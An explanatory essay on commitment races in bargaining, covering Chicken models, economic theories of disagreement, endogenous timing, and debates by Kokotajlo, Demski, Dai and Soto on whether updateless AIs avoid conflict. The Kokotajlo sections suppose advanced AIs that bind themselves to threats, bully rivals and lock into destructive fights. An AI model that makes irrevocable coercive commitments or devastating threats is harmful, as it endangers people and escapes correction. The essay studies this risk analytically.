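This reasoning depends on the prior. If 30 percent of opponents are unresponsive instead of 5 percent, the committed agent loses 300 points instead of 50 over 100 meetings. An updateless agent whose prior allowed for such an error could follow a policy that becomes more cautious after a few crashes. If its prior treated the 5 percent as certain, no number of crashes would make it swerve.

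DiGiovanni identifies two kinds of uncertainty that can make it reasonable to risk conflict. The first comes from private information. Suppose two sides could fight over a prize of 100, fighting costs each of them 10, and each privately estimates its chance of winning at 70 percent. Each expects 60 from fighting, so no division of the prize satisfies both. They could agree to divide it according to their real chances, but neither can check the other's estimate and both have a reason to exaggerate. The second kind, uncertainty about what the other side has committed to, can cause conflict even between agents that know each other's strength exactly, because each can insist that the other would be better off conceding nearly everything than fighting.

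DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents accept them, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But some AIs may have values or priors that make the gamble attractive. In the 60 percent example, locking in was worthwhile as long as r was below 1/5. If conflict left each AI with -100 points instead of 0, r would have to be below 1/15. For an AI that still got 30 points from conflict, locking in would be worthwhile as long as r was below 1/2.

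### Economic models of disagreement

Economists have built formal models of Schelling's idea that commitments can cause bargaining to fail. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982), two bargainers simultaneously choose what share to demand and whether to try to commit to it. If their demands are incompatible, each learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. They then simultaneously decide whether to back down, and they fail to agree if neither does.

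Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reproduces the main result in a simpler model. Backing down is prohibitively expensive with probability q and otherwise free, independently for each side. A bargainer who backs down accepts the other's offer, and if both back down, they also split whatever remains. Suppose that both were going to demand 50 out of 100 and one of them considers asking for 75. Bargainers who can back down for free do so here:

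| After one side raises its demand to 75 | It gets | Chance if q = 40% | Chance if q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can back down | 0 | 16% | 36% |
| Only the other can back down | 75 | 24% | 24% |
| Only the side that raised can back down | 50 | 24% | 24% |
| Both can back down | 62.5 | 36% | 16% |
| **Average** | | **52.5** | **40** |

A bargainer who expects the other side to back down risks little by asking for more. Raising the demand therefore beats an even split when q, the chance that a commitment holds, is 40 percent, but not when it is 60 percent. Dutta proves that if q is below 1/2, every equilibrium has some risk of disagreement. Crawford likewise found that efficient equilibria typically exist when commitments are likely to hold, and that some disagreement is unavoidable when commitments are unlikely enough to hold.

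Conflict is still possible when commitments are reliable. Dutta also finds an equilibrium, for every q between 0 and 1, in which both sides demand too much. When q is 60 percent, both demand 80, fail to agree 36 percent of the time, and average 32 points each.

*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) studies irrevocable commitments that cost a small amount to make. No compromise is stable in the model. If one side commits to demanding half, the other can accept the remaining half without paying to commit. But then the first side does better by demanding everything. In two equilibria, one side gets the whole surplus, and in the only symmetric equilibrium, the two sides fail to agree with high probability.

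In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 version, an attempt to commit succeeds only with probability q. Both sides then try to commit to taking everything. If one side does this, the other side gets nothing whenever that attempt succeeds, so it risks nothing more by making the same demand, and it wins the whole prize if its own attempt is the only one to succeed. The two fail to agree when both attempts succeed, which happens with probability q². If attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, 81 percent of negotiations fail, and each side averages less than 10 points out of 100.

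Here, conflict becomes more likely as commitments become more reliable, the opposite of Crawford's result. Dutta attributes the difference to what the models assume about failed attempts to commit. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a bargainer whose attempt fails must back down, whatever the opponent does. In Crawford's model, backing down is a choice, and a bargainer who expects the opponent to back down would rather hold firm.

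Dutta also finds less conflict when the cost of backing down can take a whole range of values and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding. A larger demand then makes the opponent less willing to concede, because conceding leaves them with less, so bargainers have another reason to moderate their demands. Disagreement disappears if both sides face the same cost, and also if their costs are independent and tend to be high. Chlaß and Miettinen, reviewing earlier work, report that when the cost of backing down is certain, commitments typically affect who gets what but don't cause conflict.

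The damage from a clash also depends on how long the commitments last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random times. The two sides start with incompatible demands and reach a deal once one side's commitment has worn off, so the clash delays the deal but doesn't prevent it. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the eventual terms. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024), bargainers either agree immediately or make incompatible demands and later take a loss to concede. Kokotajlo's AIs can neither wait for their commitments to wear off nor concede, because they have committed to punishing bullies however long the conflict lasts.

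Adding parties can make bargaining less efficient. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if a deal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the parties few enough. If a deal needs only a majority, every equilibrium is efficient, because the proposer can leave out whoever insists on too much.

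### Simultaneous commitments in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen also ran a treatment in which the proposer and the responder each committed to a minimum share of the €12 before seeing the other's commitment. There was no deal if the minimums added up to more than €12. The subjects played 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In theory, the proposer should wait and see what the responder demands, so the responder should still commit to €10.

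Both sides committed, and by the last rounds nearly all of them had settled on €5 or €6 and incompatible commitments had become very rare. The chance of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points per round. By the end, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary ultimatum game, where neither side could commit.

This experiment does not directly test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction, because its commitments were free and always held. It also made coordination easy, since there was an obvious even split and the subjects had 16 rounds to find it. An agent that makes one irrevocable commitment gets no practice. Agreement was harder to reach in Roth's lottery-ticket experiments, where unequal prizes could suggest more than one fair split.

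## How long to learn before committing, and how rivals shorten that time

An agent that learns its opponent's position before acting avoids conflicting commitments, but the opponent can commit first while the agent is learning. How long an agent should spend learning therefore depends partly on how soon it expects its rivals to commit.

### Committing now or looking first

A model of Chicken with two dates illustrates the trade-off. At the first date, the agent either commits to daring or keeps thinking. At the second, it finds out whether the rival has committed. With probability r, the rival committed before the first date without the agent knowing. With probability s, the rival has not yet committed but will do so while the agent thinks. Any driver who sees in time that the other has committed swerves.

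An agent that commits now crashes if the rival has already committed. Otherwise the rival sees the commitment and swerves, so an agent that commits now loses 10r points on average. An agent that waits swerves and loses 1 point if the rival has committed by the second date. If the rival hasn't, the agent commits then and loses nothing. An agent that waits therefore loses r + s points on average, so committing now is better when s is greater than 9r.

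Suppose r is 2 percent, so that committing now carries an expected loss of 0.2 points. If s is 10 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.12 points, so the agent should wait. If s is 30 percent, it is 0.32 points, so the agent should hurry. The agent knows no more about bargaining in the second case and faces the same danger of a crash, so it hurries only because its rival is more likely to hurry.

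Since r and s can't add up to more than 1, committing early is never worthwhile when r is above 1/10. The threshold is the same for unresponsive opponents, because a rival that has already committed without the agent seeing it will dare no matter what the agent does.

The two probabilities usually move together, since a rival that is likely to commit soon may well have done so already. Suppose the rival has a 1 percent chance of committing on any given day and has been able to do so for one day, so r is 1 percent. If the agent needs nine days to find out what the rival has done, s is about 8.6 percent and the agent should wait, but if it needs ten days, s is about 9.5 percent and it should commit now. Once the rival has had eleven days, r is above 10 percent and the agent should wait, however long it takes to find out. Agents therefore have the most reason to commit blindly when their rivals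 have only just become able to commit, and less reason if they can check on each other quickly.

Thinking longer before committing may also help the agent avoid mistakes, such as a demand that others find outrageous. If avoiding them is worth v points on average, committing now is better only if s is greater than 9r + v. With r at 2 percent and v at 0.2 points, s would have to exceed 38 percent.

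### When both sides choose their timing

The rival decides when to commit by the same reasoning, so the agent can't treat s as given. Suppose two identical drivers each choose between committing immediately and waiting until the second date. If both wait, each is equally likely to commit first, so each loses half a point on average. If only one waits, that driver loses 1 point and the other loses nothing. If both commit immediately, each loses 10 points.

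These are the payoffs of Chicken, with committing at once in place of daring and waiting in place of swerving. The drivers wanted to commit to settle who would swerve, but now they face the same contest over who will commit, with the same equilibria. In two of them, one driver commits at once and the other waits. In the third, which is symmetric, each commits at once with probability 1/19, so they crash with probability 1/361. Each driver then faces r = 1/19 and s = 9/19, where s is the chance that the rival waits and then commits first. Since s = 9r, neither driver has a reason to change.

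In this equilibrium, each driver loses about 0.53 points on average, only slightly more than the 0.5 each would lose if both were sure to wait. But the equilibrium requires each driver to know how often the other commits. If each puts that chance at 1 percent, each expects to lose 0.1 points by committing at once and about 0.5 by waiting, so both commit and lose 10 points. The same happens whenever both estimates are below 1/19, or about 5.3 percent. The drivers meet only once, so neither can correct the mistake.

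Waiting may also help both sides, for instance by letting them discover a better deal. Suppose that each driver gains 0.3 points if neither commits at once. Each then loses only 0.2 points if both wait, but a driver who commits while the other waits loses nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each now commits at once with probability 1/46, so immediate commitment becomes less likely but remains possible. If the shared gain were above half a point, a driver who expected the other to wait would prefer to wait too.

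### Firms that choose when to move

Economists have studied the same choice in markets with two producers. If one firm fixes its output first, the other usually produces less to avoid depressing the price, and the first firm earns more than it would if both chose at the same time. Economists call the first firm a *Stackelberg leader*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, and the result of simultaneous choices the *Cournot outcome*. Van Damme and Hurkens note in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996) that von Stackelberg thought theory could not in general determine which firm would become the leader.

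Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, made the order of moves part of the game. In their action commitment game, each firm chooses its output in one of two periods. If both choose in the same period, neither sees the other's choice beforehand. If only one chooses in the first period, the other sees that output before choosing its own.

Suppose that the price is 20 minus total output, and that each unit costs one firm 10 to make and the other 8. Van Damme and Hurkens give formulas for the profits when each firm either commits to the output it would choose as leader or waits. With the high-cost firm's profit first, they give:

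| | Low-cost firm commits to 7 units | Low-cost firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **High-cost firm commits to 4 units** | −4, 7 | 8, 16 |
| **High-cost firm waits** | 2.25, 24.5 | 7.1, 21.8 |

As in Chicken, each firm does best by committing while the other waits, and worst when both commit. In two equilibria of the full game, one firm leads and the other follows. In a third, both firms commit to their Cournot outputs in the first period, even though waiting never does worse than committing to that output and sometimes does better.

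Van Damme and Hurkens choose between the two leaders by *risk dominance*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion for picking the less risky of two equilibria. In a game with two options each, the criterion multiplies the loss each player would take by departing alone from an equilibrium, and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. If the low-cost firm leads, it would lose about 2.7 by waiting instead, and the high-cost firm would lose 6.25 by committing too, so the product is about 17. If the high-cost firm leads, the losses are about 0.9 and 9, so the product is about 8. Risk dominance therefore selects the low-cost firm as leader.

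The table also shows why committing is riskier for the high-cost firm. It gains from committing only if its rival has less than about a 12 percent chance of committing, while the low-cost firm gains at chances of up to 23 percent. Comparing only two options can be misleading in such games, so van Damme and Hurkens also proved the result for the full game, where the firms can commit to any output.

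In Chicken, the same criterion favours the driver who would lose less in a crash. If A would lose 5 points and B would lose 10, the product is 4.5 when A dares and 2 when B dares. But the criterion does not distinguish between identical drivers, and drivers who differ can use it only if they know each other's losses and expect each other to follow it. An agent that commits before learning about its opponent lacks the information it needs to apply the criterion.

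Uncertainty about the rival's commitment makes waiting more attractive. In the same market, if the high-cost firm commits to 6 units, the low-cost firm can earn 9 by waiting and adjusting. If the high-cost firm is equally likely to commit to 4 or 8 units, the low-cost firm earns 16 or 4 by adjusting, for an average of 10. A firm that has already fixed its output gains nothing from this variation because it can't adjust.

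Firms may also be uncertain about demand. Van Damme and Hurkens report that a model by Sadanand and Sadanand always has an equilibrium in which the firms move at the same time, early if demand is certain and late if it is very uncertain. In a model by Spencer and Brander, a firm that knows much more about demand than its rival may become the leader. So an agent with a lot to learn has a reason to wait. But an opponent may react to being studied, unlike demand or the broken bridge.

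People seem to wait more often than the theory predicts. In Hamilton and Slutsky's other game, the firms first announce which period they will produce in, then choose their outputs in the periods they announced. In theory, both should announce the first period. *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* reports an experiment in which a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second period.

Limited reasoning may explain some of this restraint. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, assume that players differ in how many steps ahead they think. With a realistic average number of steps, their model rules out the equilibria with a Stackelberg leader. It predicts Cournot outcomes, sometimes after a delay, and some first movers that commit to an output between the Cournot and Stackelberg leader levels. Agents that reason further than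 people might race harder, though players in these games risk only lost profits and know the rules in advance.

### Kokotajlo's argument

*The Commitment Races problem* applies this incentive to advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. Kokotajlo uses *consequentialists* for the agents at risk, the bullies and cowards who judge actions purely by their expected consequences. If someone destroyed all of a consequentialist's good options to force a concession, it would choose among the remaining options just as it would if an accident had destroyed the good ones. Philosophers often use the term *consequentialist* more broadly, but Kokotajlo excludes agents that value obeying a moral law for its own sake, because under a loose enough definition every agent would count as one.

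Such an agent gives in to a credible threat unless its reputation is worth more than the concession. In Kokotajlo's example, even a consequentialist would refuse to give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if it expected that giving in would invite much more bullying. In Chicken, crashing scores 9 points less than swerving, so an agent gains by crashing once only if the crash makes more than nine later drivers swerve instead of dare. Kokotajlo is concerned with cases where the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too weak, to justify resisting.

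Repeated dealings don't necessarily remove the problem. Under the *folk theorem* of game theory, players who meet often enough and care enough about the future can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, because each expects punishment for departing from it. Kokotajlo infers that an agent that commits first to punishing departures from its preferred arrangement can get others to accept that arrangement, even when reputation matters.

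Consequentialists therefore want to influence those who commit later and avoid being influenced by those who commit earlier, and they can do both by committing sooner. Kokotajlo compares this to the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. Suppose the pot starts at $5 and doubles whenever a player passes. Whoever takes it gets 80 percent, and the other player gets the rest. The game has four turns. If the second player passes on the last one, the pot doubles to $80 and the first player gets 80 percent of it.

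On the last turn of the centipede game, the second player prefers taking $32 to passing and getting $16. Expecting this, the first player would take $16 on the turn before instead of passing and getting $8, and the same reasoning works back to the first turn. The first player therefore takes the pot at once, and the players get $4 and $1, although they would have got $8 and $32 if they had both passed until the last turn. In a commitment race, passing corresponds to spending more time learning, and taking the pot to committing. Both sides would gain from more learning, but each is afraid that the other will commit first. Commitment races are more dangerous in one way, because two bargainers can commit at the same time, whereas the players in the centipede game take turns and can't both take the pot.

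One objection is that an advanced AI wouldn't be stupid enough to make a commitment whose bad consequences even a human can foresee. Kokotajlo replies that the AI has to weigh the benefit of learning more against the benefit of influencing others early, so it will commit sooner than would otherwise be best. When it commits, it may therefore be less wise than we are, at least in some relevant respects. An AI that is already wiser than we are might still make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. The two-date model supports this reply only when the AI's rivals are much more likely to commit soon than to have committed already. In that case, a clever AI may correctly conclude that committing early is better.

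In replying to the objection that damaging fights are rare among people, Kokotajlo also gives reasons why reputation might restrain AIs less. Some AI bullies might be harder to retaliate against than humans. AIs might also be able to make threats so devastating that a victim would not resist them just to protect its reputation. Or the victim might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. These are reasons for concern rather than evidence that AIs would behave this way, and they depend on how many powerful AIs there are and how well each could defend itself.

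Kokotajlo called the claims "weakly held" and was not certain that the problem was big, but added in 2020 that it was among the most important things to think about. Kokotajlo thought that solving bargaining might matter even more than giving AIs the right values, because even an AI with good values could do great harm if it became locked into fights with other powerful agents.

### Learning an opponent's move by thinking

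The two-date model uses calendar time, but Kokotajlo treats clock time as only a helpful metaphor for the order in which agents learn about each other. Suppose B decides on Friday to swerve because she has worked out that A will commit to daring. A makes that commitment the following Monday without having thought about B. B decided three days earlier, but A is first in the sense that matters, because only B was responding to the other's choice.

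An agent can fall behind in a commitment race just by thinking about its rival. Even if B never sees A commit, she may understand him well enough to know what he would do. If she is a consequentialist, that conclusion affects her as much as watching him throw out his steering wheel in a game of Chicken.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a post by the decision theorist Abram Demski, shows the difficulty in a puzzle with no bargaining. A predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one, which always holds a smaller sum. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out whether the first box is full. Once it knows, it gets more by taking both boxes, whatever the first one holds. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the first box empty, so the agent loses the larger sum by working out what the predictor did and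 acting on it.

Demski's solution has the agent reason for a short time, choose a policy, and then reason for longer, using what it learns only as the policy directs. If the first stage is short enough, the agent doesn't know what the predictor did when it chooses, and the predictor can work out which policy the agent will choose. The best policy is then to leave the second box, so the predictor fills the first one.

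The first stage must be long enough that the agent's beliefs are no longer chaotic when it chooses its policy, but short enough that the agent hasn't yet learned what it needs to ignore. In the version of counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, an agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute must choose its policy even earlier, when it takes crazier possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose how long the first stage should be.

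Demski also expects the results to change sharply when two such agents have first stages of different lengths, but does not work out how. In Chicken, an agent with a shorter first stage might commit to daring while the other was still thinking, and the other would then deduce this and swerve. Each agent would therefore have a reason to make its first stage shorter than it would if it were alone. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is strongest in *acausal bargaining*, where agents that may never communicate respond to what they predict about each other. Many others may then be observing an agent's thoughts, so it cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking longer.

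An agent that carefully decides how long to think runs into the same problem. In the two-date model, it needs to estimate r and s, which describe what the rival has likely done and is likely to do. The better its estimates, the more it learns about the rival's commitment. If it estimates that r is close to 1, meaning the rival has almost certainly committed, it swerves, just as it would have after looking. It could estimate r and s roughly from what agents in general tend to do, but a rough estimate might fall on the wrong side of the threshold. It could also study bargaining in general and leave particular opponents until last, but a good enough theory of bargaining also predicts what many opponents will demand.

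Kokotajlo did not claim to have discovered the problem. Kokotajlo credited Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Demski with describing the version in which agents reason about each other, and dated the discussion to at least 2016, later corrected to 2009. The main puzzle already appeared in online discussions in 2009. In Chicken, an agent with little computing power can commit to daring without working out what its opponent will do. A more powerful opponent can predict this and swerve, so the weaker reasoner wins. Some participants doubted this, because a rational agent should never regret having more computing power when it can always use less.

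Others pointed out that moving second is sometimes an advantage, so players have no reason to race to commit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the other's move can always win, and a buyer and seller who are both unsure of the market price may each prefer the other to name a price first. For Chicken, one suggestion was that probably neither player will be first in the order of reasoning, because both want to be. Another was that an agent can't safely become first by thinking less, because an opponent that reasons the same way may do the same. If both then commit to daring before working out what the other will do, they crash.

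## Why updatelessness does not settle when to commit

An agent hurries to commit because it expects to act differently once it knows more. An updateless agent seems to have no such reason to hurry. It can study its opponents for as long as it likes and then work out what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, ignoring anything it has since learned that would weaken its position. If its rivals expect it to do this, it gets the benefits of an early commitment without having made one.

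The house sale shows the appeal of reconstructing an earlier prior. The late buyer, who froze his prior after reading the seller's letter, paid $19,000. But a buyer who can reconstruct how things looked before any letters arrived, and act on that view, refuses. Sellers who know this never send the letter. He can put off the decision to be updateless for years and still act as an early agent would.

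In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that this hope rests on two large assumptions. The buyer must manage to act on his earlier point of view when the moment comes, and sellers must believe that he will. Updateful and updateless agents do the same thing in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent would have to override a strong default of acting on current knowledge in the one decision that matters. It would also have to work out afterwards what would have been best beforehand. And an opponent that sees updateful behaviour as normal may not believe that this agent is an exception.

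DiGiovanni grants that if both assumptions hold, the agent avoids one kind of bad commitment. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because each had bound itself to a different idea of fairness. If one of them had just never thought of the other's idea, it could have kept thinking, discovered it, and asked what it would have chosen had it known. The discovery would not have weakened its bargaining position. More generally, an updateless agent need not rush into a commitment that ignores useful and harmless information.

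### Two updateless drivers

An updateless agent does not let its choice depend on what it knows about the other side's demand, because an opponent can exploit that dependence. When both agents do this, neither policy responds to the other, so they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, even if one acts a year after the other.

Suppose each driver's prior gives the other a 3 percent chance of daring. A driver who dares expects 0.03 × (−10) = −0.3. A driver who swerves expects 0.97 × (−0.5) + 0.03 × (−1) = −0.515. Both therefore dare, and both get −10. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

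| Each driver's estimate that the other dares | Expected from daring | Expected from swerving | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −0.505 | Both dare and get −10 |
| 3% | −0.3 | −0.515 | Both dare and get −10 |
| 1/19 (about 5.3%) | −0.526 | −0.526 | Either choice is equally good |
| 8% | −0.8 | −0.54 | Both swerve and get −0.5 |

If both drivers put the chance that the other will dare below 1/19, both dare, so their estimates are too low. If both put it above 1/19, both swerve, so their estimates are too high, but they lose little by the mistake. If one driver's estimate is 3 percent and the other's is 8 percent, the first dares, the second swerves, and there is no crash. The outcome depends on estimates that the drivers formed without consulting each other. If A found out that B's estimate was 3 percent, A could infer that B will dare, and could swerve. But A's policy rules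 out making A's choice depend on B's.

The drivers can crash even if each sees the other's policy before acting. Suppose each believes beforehand that 5 percent of opponents are unresponsive and the rest are predictors. At 5 percent, committing to daring is the better policy, so both adopt it, and each becomes the unresponsive opponent that the other thought was rare. Each then sees that the other is committed to daring, but both follow their policies and crash.

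If the drivers were exact copies and knew it, they would not crash. Both would choose the same probability *d* of daring, so each would average −0.5 − 9.5*d*², which is highest when *d* is zero. An agent that only suspects the other is a copy, and expects it to swerve otherwise, should still swerve if it puts the chance of a copy above 5 percent. This threshold rises with the size of the prize. It is about 17 percent in the race to lock in 60 percent of a resource, and about 44 percent for a lock-in of 90 percent.

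DiGiovanni doubts that capable AIs will be so alike. Two AIs may share the same ideal decision theory and still differ in how they model a problem or in which evidence about other agents they notice first. An agent that assumes others reason as it does can also lose to one that reasons differently. Wei Dai, who helped originate updateless decision theory, gave an example in September 2023. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose most of a population reasons updatelessly and cooperates on the assumption that others reason the same way, while a few members reason conventionally and betray, and nobody can tell who they are. If players are paired at random, the conventional reasoners do better.

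### A race to know less

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) described the difficulty four years earlier. Demski had tended to treat updateless decision theory (UDT) as the ideal that other theories should approximate. An updateless agent can bully updateful ones, but when two updateless agents meet, each has to choose without looking at the other. Demski compares this to people writing their decisions on slips of paper, which is a poor way to coordinate. Other kinds of agents may also have to guess what the other will do, but they can use past experience to do so.

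An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game, announcing its rules before anyone else does while also knowing how everyone will react to them. Two such agents would enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each would try to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own while having to avoid learning anything that might change its mind.

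Agents in a commitment race also have more options to compare as they move to more general rules. In Chicken, a driver chooses between two acts. A driver who will see the other's move chooses among four policies. A driver who will see which of those four policies the other has, and can dare or swerve in response to each, chooses among sixteen rules. Yet an agent that wants to commit first, and to be simple enough for others to predict, has less time to compare its options and must use a cruder method.

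Demski traces the failure to the prior. An updateless agent coordinates with itself by choosing from behind a veil of ignorance. Its selves in the heads and tails branches act on the same prior, so their actions fit together. It is reasonable to assume that one agent has one prior. Different people also have similar expectations in practice, because they have learned a lot from living in the same world for a long time. But agents that set aside what they have learned lose that source of similarity, and they can't check which priors the others are using.

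Game theorists usually explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium by assuming they play many times, in reality or in imagination. Demski suspects that agents need something like this repetition, and so need to update in some sense, if only on their own reasoning. But repetition does not guarantee a good equilibrium, because the folk theorem allows many equilibria in repeated games, including very bad ones.

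In the discussion of Demski's post, one participant argued that nobody could exploit an updateless agent for thinking too much. The agent they described finds the highest payoff it can prove each act guarantees, then takes the act with the best guarantee. The participant said it would swerve for a madman but crash into a clever opponent who had turned himself into a madman to exploit it, so clever opponents would have no reason to do that.

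Dai's counterexample again involved a weaker reasoner, a human who resolves not to swerve. The agent can prove that the human won't swerve, so it swerves. The participant agreed that a human who trusted the agent's proofs could win this way. The agent could avoid losing this way only by not treating its own proof as a fixed fact. Decision theorists call that *logical updatelessness*, and Dai said that nobody knew how to achieve it in general.

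Dai suggested spending any superhuman amount of computation on philosophy first, and letting an AI look for flaws in its decision theory before relying on it. This would reduce careless commitments, but it also means waiting, which is riskier the sooner rivals are likely to commit.

In September 2023, Dai's list of open problems still included commitment races that extend into reasoning and the lack of a workable form of logical updatelessness. A researcher with a different theory of learning agents disagreed that such problems were wide open. In that theory, each agent first tries for its best possible payoff, then gradually lowers its demand until the agents' demands are compatible. Very similar agents reach an efficient and equal outcome in a symmetric two-player game. Dissimilar agents may not, and an agent that lowers its demand more slowly gets more. The researcher acknowledged that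 if agents can also choose how slowly to concede, that choice resembles Chicken, with conceding slowly corresponding to daring. Dai was not persuaded that the approach would work.

### How much to learn

Martín Soto had worked with Demski on extending updatelessness to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. In February 2024 he addressed a claim he had often heard, that conflict won't be a problem for superintelligent AIs because they will be updateless. His argument starts from a trade-off. An agent benefits from learning, but it loses bargaining power when its actions depend on what it learns. This trade-off arises separately for every fact the agent might learn.

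It also applies to learning from one's own mistakes. Suppose the agent meets the same opponent once a week for a year. It gives the opponent a 5 percent chance of being unresponsive, and otherwise expects a predictor that moves first each week and cares about its total over the 52 meetings. To yield is to best-respond, which means swerving whenever the opponent dares. The agent's totals for the year are:

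| The agent's policy | Against a predictor | Against an unresponsive opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield from the start | −52 | −52 | −52 |
| Dare until one crash, then yield | −61 | −61 | −61 |
| Dare until six crashes, then yield | 0 | −106 | −5.3 |
| Always dare | 0 | −520 | −26 |

An agent that yields after one crash learns too easily, because it gives a predictor reason to crash on purpose. The predictor would lose 52 points over the year by swerving every week, but only 10 by crashing once and then daring against an agent that gives way. Even five crashes would lose it only 50 points. Six would lose it 60, so it swerves every week against the third policy, which yields only after six crashes. An agent that never learns does as well as the third policy against predictors but loses far more against an unresponsive opponent.

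The agent can calculate that six is the right number only because its prior includes how much the opponent loses in a crash. If a predictor loses 5 points per crash instead of 10, it loses 30 over six crashes, so it would be willing to crash six times, and the agent would lose 106 points against every opponent. The agent should have held out for eleven. It could try to learn the opponent's losses first, but then the opponent would have a reason to make those losses look small.

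Soto argues that an agent does not escape the problem by learning everything and only then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises for the procedure that makes this decision. Suppose the agent has a filter that controls which information it acts on, and a predictor has just dared. If the agent weighs this news before deciding whether to let it through, it compares −1 for using the news with −10 for ignoring it, and lets it through. The predictor dared because it foresaw this. If the agent had instead set the filter beforehand to block all news of opponents' moves, the predictor would have swerved. But blocking this news amounts to a policy of daring whatever the opponent does, which is good only if fewer than one opponent in ten is unresponsive. The agent has to estimate that proportion when it sets the filter.

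Soto gave the same answer to others who proposed software that quarantines dangerous information. He allows one exception. An agent that knew exactly when a fact would be useful could commit to using it only then. If the only use for the trillionth digit of pi were to answer a quiz question, the agent could compute the digit for the quiz, forget it, and keep its bargaining position everywhere else. But agents seldom know every use of a fact in advance.

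The positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing don't form a single scale. With three facts to consider, there are eight ways to choose which of them to ignore. An agent that ignores only what its opponent has committed to and an agent that ignores only what its opponent can afford are each more updateless than the other in one respect. Soto and Demski studied agents that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them as they compute. Soto concluded that the theory leaves the choice of what to update on as a free parameter. An agent has to make that choice using the beliefs it holds at the time, and agents with different beliefs will choose differently.

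Soto thinks AIs might notice that discoveries in some areas are usually safe, and might find such patterns reliable enough to avoid commitment races in practice. He is unsure how reliable the patterns would be, and even less sure how many agents would believe in them before doing much thinking.

Advocates of the hopeful view often reply that superintelligent AIs will find a way to reach agreement, since they solve many problems that humans can't. Soto answers that this inference works when a task's difficulty stays fixed as the AI improves, as it does for beating a human at Go. It fails for a task like beating a copy of oneself at Go, which never gets easier. He thinks bargaining between superintelligences is closer to the second case, because both sides get better at finding agreements and also at getting a little more than their share. He grants that the first ability might grow faster,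 but considers this a further assumption that needs defending.

Soto listed several conditions for the hopeful view, including that most superintelligences converge on the same high degree of updatelessness and that they easily reach efficient deals without falling into commitment races. He thought it was clearly not "very likely" (above 80 percent) that the whole list would hold, and he personally put the probability below 50 percent. These figures are his judgement and do not come from a model. He later said that direct agreements between AIs that interact with each other were among the likelier items on the list.

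### Seeing without responding

Soto had described the updateless agent as scared of learning. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this gets updatelessness backwards, because an updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted and so never needs to stay ignorant. The only exception he allowed was an opponent that punishes the agent simply for knowing something, and such an opponent would lose by doing so.

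Soto agreed with the description of updatelessness and said that his talk of fear had been a caricature. He meant the choice, made in advance, of whether a future action should depend on a future piece of information. No rule makes that choice correctly for every set of beliefs an agent might have. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and their policies may then conflict. He had read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would arrive at compatible beliefs, and he asked Yudkowsky to point him to one.

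The example of the drivers who crash while watching each other supports Soto here. Each driver knows everything about the other, including its policy. This knowledge doesn't harm them, as Yudkowsky says, but it doesn't help them either, because neither policy uses it.

Yudkowsky's remark about opponents that lose by punishing knowledge applies to the predictor, which has no reason to dare against an agent that will dare in reply. But an opponent that committed before it could learn anything about the agent took the same gamble as the agent, for the same reason, so it isn't punishing the agent for what it knows.

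A related reply to Soto was that information can never hurt an updateless agent, because the agent can always do what its ignorant self would have done. This is true when judged by the ignorant self's probabilities. It offers little protection when those probabilities are wrong, for instance when 30 percent of opponents are unresponsive and the agent's prior is 5 percent.

### Thinking freely and ignoring observations

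Another proposal is for the agent to update on everything it works out by reasoning but stay updateless about what it observes. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the proposal's proponent expected commitment races to end reasonably as a result. The agent would still pay in the counterfactual mugging with a coin, since it learns the result by observation. It would refuse to pay in the version with a digit of pi once it had computed the digit, but such cases might be rare enough to ignore.

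Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, doubted that the line between reasoning and observation is sharp. A defender of the distinction answered that a mathematical question has only one possible answer, which an agent with unlimited computing power could find without looking at the world, whereas facts the agent has not yet observed could turn out in many ways.

In bargaining, an agent that reads its opponent's source code observes which program the opponent runs, but has to work out by reasoning what that program will do. Suppose that, in a game of Chicken, the opponent is a driver that committed to daring before it had thought about anyone else. An agent that updates on its reasoning concludes that this driver will dare, so it swerves and gets −1. Any driver that can foresee this has a reason to commit before thinking.

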